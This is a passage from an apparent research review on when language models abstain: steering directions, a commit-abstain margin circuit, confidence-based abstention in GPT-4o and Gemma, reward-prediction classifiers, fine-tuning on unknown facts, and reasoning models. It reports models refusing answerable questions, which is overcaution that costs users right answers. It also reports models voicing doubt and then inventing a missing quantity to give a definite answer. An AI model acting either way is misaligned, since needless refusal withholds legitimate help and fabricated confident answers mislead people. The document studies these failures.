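A direction in a model's hidden states that controls abstention need not be specific to missing knowledge. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. They averaged the difference in hidden states across 64 pairs to get a direction. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often on fictional subjects. Directions computed from ambiguous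 questions and from harmful requests had some of the same effect. A gate based on position along one of these directions might therefore block a question because it is vague.

Nguyen and colleagues offer an account of why a warning can fail to change the answer. They start from the commit-abstain margin, the gap between the model's best scores for an answer token and an "I don't know" token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin also splits into contributions, provided one holds the final normalisation factor fixed:

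margin = constant terms + Σ (contribution of each attention head and feed-forward block)

If early components contribute +3 and +2 to the margin and a late one contributes −4, the margin is +1 and the model answers, despite the late component's strong push towards abstaining.

Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every head and feed-forward block to find which components matter. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed every dial toward on, and another pushed every dial toward off. A component belongs to the circuit if its dial resisted the push. Across the ten models, the circuit contained a median of 5.2% of all components.

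The components that promote answering tend to come earlier. Up to about 80% of the way through the layers, the margin in favour of answering rose even on questions where the model eventually abstained. The components that promote abstention mostly act after that, and often too weakly. Strengthening them by up to three times lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. Multiplying them by 1,000 had hardly more effect than multiplying them by 100, because normalisation discards the extra length.

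A small network given the contributions separately did much better than their sum. It decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin, and abstained on only 12.7% of answerable questions. Adding the contributions into one number had discarded useful information, and a norm has the same weakness. However, these results concern questions without an answer, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to ordinary questions.

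### Does confidence drive abstention?

Kumaran and colleagues tested models on difficult but answerable factual questions. They first recorded each model's confidence when it had four answer options, then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. Confidence was a far better predictor of whether GPT-4o would abstain than the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

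Its own abstentions were expensive. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

| GPT-4o, per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 |

The model's decisions to abstain depended on its confidence but made poor use of it. Abstaining avoided 229 wrong answers but lost 337 right ones, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If that ranking held here and the scores followed normal distributions, an outside rule could have kept the most confident 43% of answers, and about 94% of them would have been right.

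To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference between its hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

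Gemma's accuracy was 59.2% when it answered a third of the questions and fell only to 53.7% when it answered 93% of them, so its confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. A probe on the hidden states just before the answer did no better, predicting correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.62 for the output probabilities. The hidden states did predict both the model's probabilities and its stated confidence, and each of those helped predict abstention independently of the other. Such a direction can make a model more or less willing to answer without making it better at choosing which questions to answer.

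### Training a classifier to fall back on abstention

A developer can also try to make abstention the model's default on unfamiliar inputs, rather than adding a gate. Kang and colleagues did this for image classification. They relied on the tendency of predictions to drift towards a constant on such inputs, which they link to shorter activation vectors. Their model predicts the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. It then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Under these rewards, an agent that knew its exact chance of being right would answer only when that chance was above 80%.

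Suppose the network can extract nothing from a strange image and falls back on the average reward of each action. With ten equally common classes, naming any one of them earns

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining earns 0, so the model abstains. An ordinary classifier learns only which class is right, and abstaining is never the right class. It falls back on the mix of labels in the training data, so it keeps naming classes.

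The results on four image datasets matched this prediction. The reward model abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward model earned more than the classifier as the shift increased.

The comparison is unfairly favourable to reward prediction because the ordinary classifier had no threshold for abstaining. If its probabilities drift towards 10% for each class, a rule to answer only above 80% would make it abstain too. Kang and colleagues' upper bound is an ordinary classifier with the best threshold for this scoring scheme, calibrated on the strange images themselves, and it did better than the reward model. The reward model's advantage is that it doesn't need those images, but the exceptions described earlier still apply to it, such as noise that activates features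 it has learned.

### Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning

Kang and colleagues later applied the idea to language models, whose fallback depends on how developers fine-tune them (train them further on example answers). Suppose those examples include 1,000 questions about the birthplaces of people the model has never encountered. If every answer is a city, the model learns to guess, because the best response that ignores the name is a plausible city. If every answer is "I don't know", that becomes the best response instead.

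*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) draws on Kang and colleagues and two other groups to argue that training a model on facts it rarely or never met in pretraining forces it to produce answers it doesn't know, and that it then answers other questions it should decline. The paper's remedy is to weight training examples by how well the model already knows them. This kept accuracy close to that of standard fine-tuning and made the model express uncertainty more often on questions it couldn't answer.

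Most such methods start by testing the model. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) labels a question known if the original model answers it correctly and unknown if it doesn't. The unknown label covers wrong answers of every cause, but a model trained on these labels may learn to decline only some of them. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse, it learned to decline most guesses but few of the errors based on a strong association.

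Results elsewhere are mixed. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models trained this way may abstain too much or too little. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), a Gemma model learned to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge, but only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. The paper concludes that the model had learned the phrase more than the limits of its knowledge.

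The test set can make such training look better than it is. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measures refusals on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones are built from false premises and invented concepts, so a model might do well by noticing invented words. The even split also raises the share of refusals that are appropriate. If a model refuses 90% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, 82% of its refusals are appropriate on a balanced test, but only 33% would be in the example of 1,000 questions at the start of this section.

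### Reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training two models to reason at length made them less likely to abstain when they should. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details and no known answer. On these questions, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary chat models they were made from. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects of their extra training.

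Raising one of these models' reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Model size, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, had almost no effect on abstention. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, for example about a missing quantity, but the model then invented the quantity and gave a definite answer. As in the commit-abstain circuit, a signal of doubt was present but didn't determine whether the model abstained.

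Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training makes models worse at abstaining. They followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Learning from example answers and from human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made it worse. If a reward gives credit for right answers and scores wrong answers the same as abstentions, c is zero in the threshold formula, and the best policy is always to guess.

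The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% may not describe current ones. The newer open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2026 still showed a preference for answering on 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless abstentions.
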